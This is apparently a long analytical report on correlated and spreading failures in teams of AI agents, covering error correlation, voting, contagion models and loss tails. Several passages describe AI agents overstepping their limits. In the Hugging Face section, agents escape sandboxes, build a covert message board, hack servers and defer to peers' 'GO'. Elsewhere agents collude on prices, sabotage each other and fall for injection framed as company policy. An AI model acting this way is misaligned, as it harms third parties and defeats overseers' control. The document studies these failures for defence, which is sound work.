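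In another test, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject, so this agreement isn't necessarily all error. Studies of correlated behaviour don't always separate shared mistakes from agreement on the right answer.

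A study of prediction markets does separate them, because each question has a known answer. People in these markets trade contracts on future events, and somebody has to decide afterwards what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models in this job: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a model from OpenAI. Each answered the same 1,189 yes-or-no questions using the same search results, and each got 81% to 82% of them right.

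The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 82.4%. A vote among models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 91% of the time. All three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven expected if their errors were independent.

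Some of these joint errors came from the shared search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. None of the ten articles mentioned him, so all three models answered no, although he did host. More models reading the same articles would probably have made the same mistake.

In other cases the models had the evidence but misjudged it in the same way. One question was whether a new budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. All three models found figures that added up to about $825 billion, but they answered no because no article confirmed that the bill had become law. The correct answer was yes. A model that reasoned differently might have answered correctly.

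Agreement was still a useful signal. When all three models gave the same answer, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% when the vote was split. But if the models had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99% of the time. A company that relied on the independence formula would expect about one error in 100 unanimous answers and get about 12.

### What makes agents more alike

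In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how several team features affect the correlation. They built 20 agents by combining four small open models with five prompt styles, such as asking for an immediate answer or asking for a plan first. The agents answered questions from five test sets under five arrangements, one of which allowed no communication.

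When two agents had different models and prompts and didn't communicate, the correlation in whether they answered correctly was about 0.35. Much of this may be because some questions are harder than others. The table shows how much each feature added.

| Feature of the pair or team | Added correlation |
|---|---|
| Same prompt style | 0.01 |
| Same model family | 0.10 |
| Hub: one agent sees the others' answers | 0.01 |
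| Tree: answers pass upwards through layers | 0.07 |
| Debate: all agents see each other's first answers and may revise | 0.12 |
| Chain: each agent sees all earlier answers | 0.18 |

Giving agents different roles or instructions may therefore make a team look more diverse than it is. The figure for model family is less certain, because Huang and colleagues also report that model family explains almost none of the variation between pairs, which is odd for an effect of that size. The effect of communication is clearer, and agents that communicate pass on mistakes as well as corrections. The code-repair team is most like the hub if its subagents report only to the orchestrator.

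More capable models may also be more alike. In Kim and colleagues' data, accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even after allowing for company and model design. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found something similar in a simulated financial market. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, and the researchers removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more similar between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

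That evidence is weaker than it appears. The analysis has 21 pairs but only seven models, so each model appears in six of them. The remaining behaviour also isn't necessarily a mistake, since two traders might both respond sensibly to a recent price trend. Still, two quite different studies found effects in the same direction, and companies tend to want the most capable model they can afford.

Ross and colleagues use a formula to show why similarity limits the benefit of adding agents. Suppose N agents make estimates whose errors each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

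(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. With ρ = 0.10, a team of 100 averages out errors about as well as nine independent agents. In the trading scenarios, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so an unlimited number of such models would average out errors no better than about two independent ones.

### Many copies of one model

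Common causes of failure are the greatest concern for teams whose agents all run on one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments from August 2026 in which copies of Claude behaved very similarly. In one, 30 agents started at the same moment to build a computer game together, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

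Choosing the same name matters little, and none of these agents was compromised. But the same tendency can do damage when agents compete for a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and they all settled on checking the queue about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent trying this tactic alone might have caused no trouble.

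Similar agents can also act together without a private channel. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A rule that two agents must approve an action depends on one checking the other, which is less likely if both would take the same shortcut.

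A shared situation can produce misalignment too. In one test, Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing their work on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts. The conflict grew as the agents reacted to each other, but it began with one mistake in how the work was assigned. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

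Shared information can also mislead a group of agents. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined, pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

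Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and many won't be Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. The code-repair team falls between these cases because its subagents share a model and instructions, but each works on different code, which should make some of their choices differ.

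### Voting when errors are correlated

Some designers of agent teams rely on voting to reach extremely low error rates. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose breaking a job into small steps, giving each step to five agents and taking a vote. If the vote is close, the system adds more agents, up to 13. The name refers to a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million. Patel and colleagues report that their design meets this standard with agents that are each wrong 5% of the time.

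They recognise that agents' errors may be correlated and give a formula for the effect:

error with voting = (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × p

In this common-cause model, the agents all succeed or fail together with probability ρ, in which case the vote is no better than one agent. Otherwise they are independent. Patel and colleagues conclude that voting can still meet the standard at correlations up to about 0.99.

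Their formula shows that this can't be right. With p = 0.05 and a correlation of only 0.01, the second term alone is 0.0005, or 500 defects per million, which is about 150 times the target.

Patel and colleagues made an algebra mistake in calculating the largest tolerable correlation. Let T be the target error rate and P the error rate if agents are independent. Setting the formula equal to T gives (T − P)/(p − P), but they use (p − T)/(p − P), which is 1 minus the correct answer. With 13 agents, the tolerable correlation is about 0.00005. With 11, the number in their example, the design misses the target even if the agents are independent, because they would still make 5.8 errors per million.

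The paper also gives measured correlations. They were 0.42 for agents on the same model, 0.18 when the agents' outputs were made more random, and 0.08 for agents from different model families. Putting these into the formula gives the following error rates:

| Agents | Correlation | Vote of five | Vote of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% |
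| Same model, more random outputs | 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Same model | 0.42 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Using different model families cuts the error rate from 5% for one agent to 0.4%, which is clearly worthwhile. But this 12-fold improvement is far smaller than the 14,700-fold improvement Patel and colleagues claim. Once errors are correlated, going from five agents to 13 also helps very little.

According to an appendix, the claimed defect rates come from the formula for independent agents, not from counting errors, so they can't be evidence that the agents were independent. One figure that seems to come from the experiments suggests they weren't. Votes were close enough to need more agents in about 11% of steps, but if each agent were independently wrong 5% of the time, at least two of five would be wrong in only 2.3% of steps. Errors may have been concentrated in difficult steps, although the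 system could also have mistaken differently worded correct answers for disagreement. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share, and that it failed on ambiguous tasks.

Even the corrected formula can underestimate the error rate. Patel and colleagues call it an upper limit, but Kota's results exceed it. With three models, an average error rate of 18% and an average correlation of 0.60, the formula gives 14%, but the vote was wrong 17% of the time. The formula doesn't account for two models sharing a mistake that the third avoids, which is enough to make the majority wrong.

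The formula can also overestimate the error rate for larger votes. If the risk of error varies smoothly from step to step, a correlation of 0.08 gives a vote of 13 an error rate of about 0.2% instead of 0.4%. Even 0.2% is more than 500 times the target, so uncertainty about the right model affects the exact figure but not the conclusion that the claim is wrong.

### What a mix of models can and cannot fix

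Using several models helps when the common cause of failure is a flaw in one of them. Ross and colleagues divide an agent's errors into a part shared with its model family, a part shared with every agent, and a part of its own. Agents from different families don't share the first part, but their errors are still correlated through the second, which includes errors caused by anything they all read.

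Suppose all 100 subagents run on one model. In 0.05% of runs a flaw in the model compromises all of them, and in another 0.05% a poisoned style guide does the same. The company then divides the team equally among four models, each with a separate 0.05% chance of a flaw. The chance that all 100 agents are compromised falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%, because one model's flaw can no longer compromise every agent. But the chance that at least 25 are compromised rises from 0.1% to about 0.25%, because a flaw in any of the four models would compromise 25 agents.

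A mixed team is more dangerous than a single-model team if 25 compromised agents can do almost as much damage as 100, but safer if disaster requires most of the team or if the models check each other's work. An attacker can also target the weakest model in a mixed team.

The calculation assumes that the poisoned guide affects every model. Some models may resist an instruction that others follow, so mixing models can provide some protection even against a shared input. That protection is weaker when an attack works across models, as some attacks did in Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests.

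Ross and colleagues' market simulations show how damaging a shared input can be. They started with a market of random traders and gradually replaced them with agents running on one of three models, two from Anthropic and one from Google. When the agents had accurate information about the asset's true value, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. Their similarity helped in this case because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

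The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments in each round, all claiming that the information overstated the true value by 25% to 30%. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the average gap between the price and the true value grew to five to seven times its size with random traders alone. The share of the agents' trades that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for the Google model and to 54% and 42% for the two Anthropic models.

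The agents in each simulated market all ran on the same AI model, so the experiment didn't directly test a mix of models. But the same comments misled all three models, which suggests a mixed market would also have done badly. The comments were explicit instructions to trade on the lower value, and every agent saw them in every round, so a single misleading page in a real job would probably have a weaker effect.

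To protect against failures from shared inputs, a company has to vary what its agents read. A poisoned forum answer reaches one agent directly if only one subagent reads it, but it reaches all 100 if the orchestrator copies it into everyone's instructions. Reviewers could also check a claim against a source that its author didn't use. However, agents that read different things may miss facts they need, and some inputs, such as the company's own specification, have to be the same for everyone.

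*Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, also recommends checks that use different methods, including human review and fixed rules. It advises treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign. In Kota's results, unanimous answers were much more accurate than split ones, which suggests some caution about that advice. The case for using different methods is stronger, since a compiler, for example, rejects invalid code no matter how many agents have approved it.

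## How one compromised agent affects the others

A shared cause, such as a poisoned style guide, compromises many agents directly. Agents can also compromise each other, so an attack on one subagent may spread to others that never saw the poisoned document.

Suppose subagent 12 of the code-repair team reads a forum answer with a planted instruction to add a certain package to the code and tell other subagents to do the same. It adds the package and writes the advice in a shared notes file. Five other subagents read the file. Four ignore the advice, but subagent 40 mistakes it for company policy, adds the package and repeats the advice in its own report. Everyone who reads that report is now exposed too. The advice could also spread through a message, a comment in the code or a memory that agents keep between jobs. False beliefs and misaligned goals can spread in the same way, even without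 an attacker.

### The reproduction number

Mathematicians model this kind of spread as a branching process, in which each compromised agent compromises some number of others, which then do the same. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent directly compromises. If five agents read each compromised agent's notes, and each reader has a 10% chance of being compromised as a result, R is 0.5.

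One compromised agent leads to R others on average in the first round, R² in the second and R³ in the third. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the average size of the whole outbreak, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Raising R from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the average from 1.1 agents to 2. Raising it by another 0.4, to 0.9, increases the average to 10.

Outbreaks also become much less predictable. Suppose the number of agents that each compromised agent compromises follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. The variance of the outbreak's size is then R/(1 − R)³, which gives these results:

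| R | Mean size | Standard deviation | Stops at the first agent | Reaches ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | 19% |

Even at R = 0.9, more than half of outbreaks involve only one or two agents. The mean size is 10 agents because a few outbreaks are very large.

Spread doesn't change the chance that at least one agent is compromised, because it can only begin after a first agent has been compromised. A company that tracks only that chance would see no difference between R = 0 and R = 0.9, although the average number of compromised agents could be ten times as high at R = 0.9.

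### What happens when R reaches 1

At R = 1, each compromised agent compromises one other on average. The expected size of each round stays the same, so the sum over rounds grows without limit and the model's mean outbreak size is infinite. Every outbreak still ends, because eventually a round compromises no new agents. With Poisson spread, half of outbreaks involve one or two agents and about 8% reach 100 or more.

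Above 1, some outbreaks die out early by chance and the rest grow until they run short of agents. In a finite team, a compromised agent's messages increasingly reach colleagues that are already compromised. If agents in a large team mix at random, the share s that becomes compromised in an outbreak that takes off satisfies

s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

With Poisson spread, s is also the chance that an outbreak becomes large. It is 18% at R = 1.1, 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2. In a team of 100 with R = 2, one compromised agent therefore leads to about 80 compromised agents four times out of five, and to only a few the rest of the time. The average, about 64, describes neither outcome well.

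When each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average (R > 1), the size of the team limits the damage. At R = 2, outbreaks are ten times as large in a team of 1,000 agents as in a team of 100. At R = 0.5, an outbreak involves two agents on average in either team.

### How a team's structure affects R

If m agents read what a compromised agent writes, and each has a chance q of becoming compromised as a result, then R = mq. The table assumes that q is 1% and compares a team in which every agent reads what all the others write with a team divided into separate groups of ten.

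| Team size | R if everyone reads everyone | R with separate groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 0.09 |

In the fully connected team, R passes 1 at just over 100 agents. A company could test this design with ten agents, see almost no spread, and then have serious outbreaks with 200, even though no agent had become easier to compromise. With separate groups, R stays the same as the team grows, and no outbreak can reach more than ten agents, but only if the groups are really separate. A notes file that every agent reads would connect them again, and so would a shared copy of the code.

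*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents that trade shares. Using published rates of successful prompt injection, Wang and Saxena conclude that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if the agents run on the most resistant model in the LivePI test. By the formula above, that implies q is more than 10%.

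Other tests produce very different results. Anthropic reported a 0.07% success rate for competition attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, and at that rate R would reach 1 only with more than 1,400 readers. At the 12.80% rate for its strongest automated attacker, eight readers would be enough. Neither rate measures q exactly. The true value could be lower, because an agent that follows a planted instruction doesn't necessarily pass on a working copy, or higher, because agents may trust a colleague's message more than a web page.

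In a hub design, subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, so most of the risk depends on that one agent. Suppose a compromised subagent has a 1% chance of compromising the orchestrator, and a compromised orchestrator has a 50% chance of compromising each of 100 subagents. A compromise that starts in a subagent stays there 99% of the time and spreads to about half the team the other 1%. One that starts in the orchestrator spreads to about half the team every time. A single average R would hide this difference, so a company with a hub should assess the orchestrator separately.

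### Experiments on how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a similar model and compared it with real agent teams. In each round, an agent that holds a false claim has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and a chance δ of dropping it. Early on, the claim spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly its connections reinforce each other. It is 100 if 101 agents all read each other, 10 if one hub exchanges messages with 100 others, and 0 in a one-way chain. An agent holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so the ratio βρ(A)/δ works like R.

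To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one agent in a team of five and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each structure.

| Structure | Chance of passing it on (β) | Chance of dropping it (δ) | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

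Each connection passed on the codeword less often in the fully connected team, perhaps because agents with more messages to read paid less attention to each one. If so, R would rise more slowly than the number of readers, but confirming this would require testing more than one team size. The chain also shows that a small team can be unsafe even when R is below 1. Each agent had only one reader, but with a 92% chance of transmission at each step, the codeword was still likely to reach the end of a five-agent chain.

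Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, because accepting a false claim is harder than repeating a codeword. They put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions and tested six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in some teams with reviewers. Because the first agent had good reason to trust its own instructions, the test measures what happens after a first failure, not how likely that failure is.

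The error spread much further when it started in a hub than in a worker. Xie and colleagues planted a notice in the hub of two frameworks, and it reached every agent in both. When they planted it in a worker instead, it reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Wording mattered just as much in another test, in which the researchers inserted false claims into the agents' messages. A bare claim seldom affected the final result, except in one framework on one type of task, where it succeeded 47% of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. Both CrewAI and the much more vulnerable LangGraph use a hub, so a team's structure alone doesn't determine its risk.

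Xie and colleagues then added a filter between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back for correction. It can also check uncertain claims against a knowledge base. Across three frameworks, the fastest setting kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own work. The strictest setting used about 4.5 times as much text per successful run as self-review did. When the filter could detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of runs avoided the error. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so the filter might do worse on claims they hadn't anticipated.

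### Spread through shared signals

Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. A subagent that needs a software library might choose the one the other agents have used most, so an early bad choice could become the team's standard.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with a version of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment on how people choose unfamiliar songs. They used 13 models, 168,480 agents and 48 new songs. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. In 16 separate groups of 720, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of these groups saw the songs in random order, and the other eight saw the most popular first.

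Showing the counts shifted every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. The shift was about nine times as large as among people when songs appeared in random order, and about four times as large when popular songs came first, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Groups of identical agents also ended up with different favourites. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

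The comparison with people is rough, since the people listened to real music and the measure was downloads. More capable models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding when popular songs came first. But Hashemi and colleagues found that the AI groups were less able than people to correct an early mistake. A company that tests a team once may therefore get a different result on the next run.

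Conformity can also break the branching model's assumption that each exposure has its own chance of compromising an agent. An agent that follows the majority may ignore one compromised agent but copy 30. Compromised agents then have little effect until their number passes a tipping point, after which the rest follow. Removing the first few after that may not help, because the new majority sustains itself. In simulations with nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, small numbers of adversarial agents caused lasting shifts of this kind. A low R in a test that starts with one compromised agent therefore doesn't rule out a collapse that starts with ten.

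In markets, the shared signal is the price. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one that hit US shares in 2010, then added 400 agents that behaved like a language model that sells when prices fall. The fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% without any attacker, because each sale lowered the price the other agents saw. Automatic trading halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed the effect.

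### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone came to act together.

The events began during training in May. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but many sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, from which agents could install software. On May 8, an agent that needed internet access to finish a spreadsheet task tried to get it by breaking into Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a file that its task lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the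 internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with later security alerts didn't know how significant the board was. In late June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and on July 4 their heavy use made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board. It resumed its security tests on July 7.

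In one of these tests, ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. By July 8, agents that were stuck had started a new board, this time using folder names as messages. They began to divide up the work, and some called themselves a "swarm".

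On July 10, an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, by July 13 they had run code on 41 servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19. After an alert that day, OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests, and on July 20 OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

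Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack couldn't have improved their scores. Most already had the correct flag, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them get around this check.

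OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the new board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

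Every agent on the board could read every other agent's messages, but some still became hubs. One coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and activity dropped. Because so many other agents stopped too, the drop doesn't show how much the attack depended on the coordinators.

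### Whether the agents followed each other

Some agents cited their peers as a reason to continue. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI describes a case in which an agent considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but concluded that it shouldn't, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. This is better evidence of influence than two agents behaving alike, because the first agent reversed its decision after the message.

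The timing also suggests that the agents influenced one another. METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The share of these agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Agents also gave up their own interests for the group. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and others recruited agents that had little of their budget left. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) interprets the incident as a form of cultural evolution, in which goals and techniques passed from agent to agent even though no agent copied itself.

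There are good reasons to doubt that the board turned well-behaved agents into attackers. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have given them a justification for what they were already inclined to do. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation, since the 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

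Some of the similarity probably also came from common causes, since most of the agents shared a model and had the same kind of problem. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. If agents can reach the same idea separately, a rapid rise in some behaviour doesn't prove that they copied one another. A fairer test would compare agents that saw the board with similar agents that didn't, but METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board.

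The evidence that the board spread capabilities is clearer. One agent found the credentials and many others used them, whatever their reasons for joining. METR also judged that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone.

Not every agent went along. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. METR's account is weakened by the investigators' heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the long records. They found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying.

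The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning, and let some agents work far longer than customers can. In later experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate at which agents attacked computer systems outside their task more than 100-fold. This suggests that such an attack is much less likely to start in ordinary use. It doesn't show how far one would spread, because a measure that makes each agent less likely to misbehave on its own may not lower R by the same amount.

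### Training, deference and defences

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of its training for agent teams, in which agents delegate work and share information through an official tool. Because collaboration helped them there, they may have learned to look for it elsewhere. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

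According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents. A subagent earns its reward by doing work another agent assigns, so it may learn to treat instructions from agents as legitimate. That would explain why a bare "GO" was so effective. But OpenAI measured communication, not obedience, and METR didn't investigate whether training caused the behaviour. Anderson leaves the question open and notes that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission. Knowing how Anthropic trained them would help show whether this kind of training is responsible.

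OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. A subagent that distrusted every agent could do no useful work, because its orchestrator is also an agent, so it has to know which agents have authority over it. Agents on the message board faced a similar problem after one accidentally impersonated another. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages by July 13. However, at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature proves only who sent a message, so a compromised orchestrator could still sign harmful instructions.

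Laboratory findings differ on how hard it is to stop misalignment from spreading. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models became more antisocial just by interacting with each other. Repeating their standing instructions often made this worse, but reinforcing the models' existing traits reduced it. Reinforcing traits doesn't require access to a model's internal workings, so a company could use this method with a model it rents.

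Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. Anderson suggests that this may partly be because researchers find it hard to simulate ideas that would spread in a large group of agents. On the Hugging Face board, the ideas that spread included working credentials and a mistaken theory about the grader, which were persuasive because the agents were stuck on that particular test. Anderson also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on misalignment that spreads through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out than an open instruction.

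## Whether extreme losses grow faster than average losses

A company that goes from 10 agents to 100 should expect its mean loss per run to rise. Whether its worst losses rise faster depends on how the agents fail and how their failures combine into harm. It also depends on whether the company measures the team's total loss, the loss per agent, or the loss from the worst single agent.

### When every failure costs the same

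Suppose each compromised agent costs the company exactly $1,000, and each agent independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. The extreme loss is the smallest amount that at most one run in 1,000 exceeds.

| Agents | Mean total loss | One-in-a-thousand total loss | Ratio | One-in-a-thousand loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $2,000 | 20 | $200 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 5 | $50 |
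| 1,000 | $10,000 | $21,000 | 2.1 | $21 |

The extreme total loss grows with the team, but the mean total loss grows proportionally faster. Per agent, the mean loss stays at $10 while the extreme loss falls from $200 to $21.

Extreme losses grow more slowly than average losses here because the mean number of compromised agents, np, grows in proportion to team size, while the standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), grows only with the square root of team size. In a large team, the one-in-a-thousand loss is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the ratio of that loss to the mean loss is roughly 1 + 3.1 × √((1 − p)/(np)). With 10,000 agents, the ratio would be about 1.3.

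No single agent can lose more than $1,000, however large the team is. But the chance that at least one agent loses $1,000 grows with the size of the team, from 9.6% with ten agents to 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000.

Now suppose a common cause compromises the whole team in two runs out of 1,000. Otherwise the agents fail independently, just often enough to keep each agent's overall risk at 1%. The mean loss doesn't change. But the whole team now fails more often than once in 1,000 runs, so the one-in-a-thousand loss is $1,000 per agent: $10,000 for ten agents, $100,000 for 100 and $1 million for 1,000. This is 100 times the mean at every team size.

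The extreme loss therefore grows exactly as fast as the mean, so adding agents no longer reduces it relative to the mean. A company that wrongly assumes its agents fail independently would underestimate its one-in-a-thousand loss by a factor of five with ten agents and almost 50 with 1,000.

An extreme loss can exceed the mean only by a limited factor. If one run in 1,000 costs at least $1 million, those runs alone add at least $1,000 to the mean. So if no run makes a profit, the one-in-a-thousand loss is at most 1,000 times the mean, and the same limit applies to the expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% of runs. As a team expands, an extreme loss of a given rarity can grow faster than the mean only until it reaches its limit.

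### When the extreme loss grows faster

Extreme losses can grow faster than average losses when serious harm requires several compromised agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised, and each compromised agent costs $1,000 to clean up after. Any three agents can also together approve a change that destroys customer data, which costs $1 million.

| Agents | Chance of the disaster | Mean loss | One-in-a-thousand loss | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% |
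|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000012% | $10 | $1,000 | $1,160 |
| 100 | 0.015% | $250 | $2,000 | $153,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | $81,200 | $1,005,000 | $1,006,000 |

From ten agents to 100, the expected shortfall grows faster than the mean, about 130-fold compared with about 25-fold. From 100 to 1,000, the mean grows faster, more than 300-fold compared with less than sevenfold. This is because the disaster goes from almost impossible to rare to common. While it is rare, it mostly raises the expected shortfall. Once it happens in 8% of runs, it also accounts for most of the mean.

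A low ratio of extreme to mean loss therefore does not show that a team is safe. The team of 1,000 agents has the lowest ratio of the three and is by far the most dangerous.

Damage may also rise faster than the number of compromised agents, for example because each one can use access that the others have gained. Suppose damage is $1,000 times the square of that number, so two compromised agents do four times as much damage as one. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the one-in-a-thousand loss is 37 times the mean for ten agents, 13 times for 100 and 4 times for 1,000. From ten agents to 1,000, both losses grow by a larger factor than the team does, but the mean grows faster than the one-in-a-thousand loss.

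With the common cause from the earlier example, the ratio instead rises from 350 to 467 and then 483. So with this kind of damage, the extreme loss grows faster than the mean only when many agents fail together, and even then only slightly faster. The growth of the loss itself may matter more to the company. A failure of the whole team costs $100,000 with ten agents and $1 billion with 1,000.

Dependence between agents can also strengthen as a team grows. Ten agents might manage with separate instructions, while 100 need a shared notes file that can mislead all of them. Suppose the team of ten is independent and the team of 100 faces the 0.2% common cause, with each agent's overall risk at 1% in both. If each compromised agent again costs $1,000, the mean loss rises tenfold, from $100 to $1,000, but the one-in-a-thousand loss rises fiftyfold, from $2,000 to $100,000. Testing agents one at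 a time would not reveal this change, because each agent's overall risk is still 1%.

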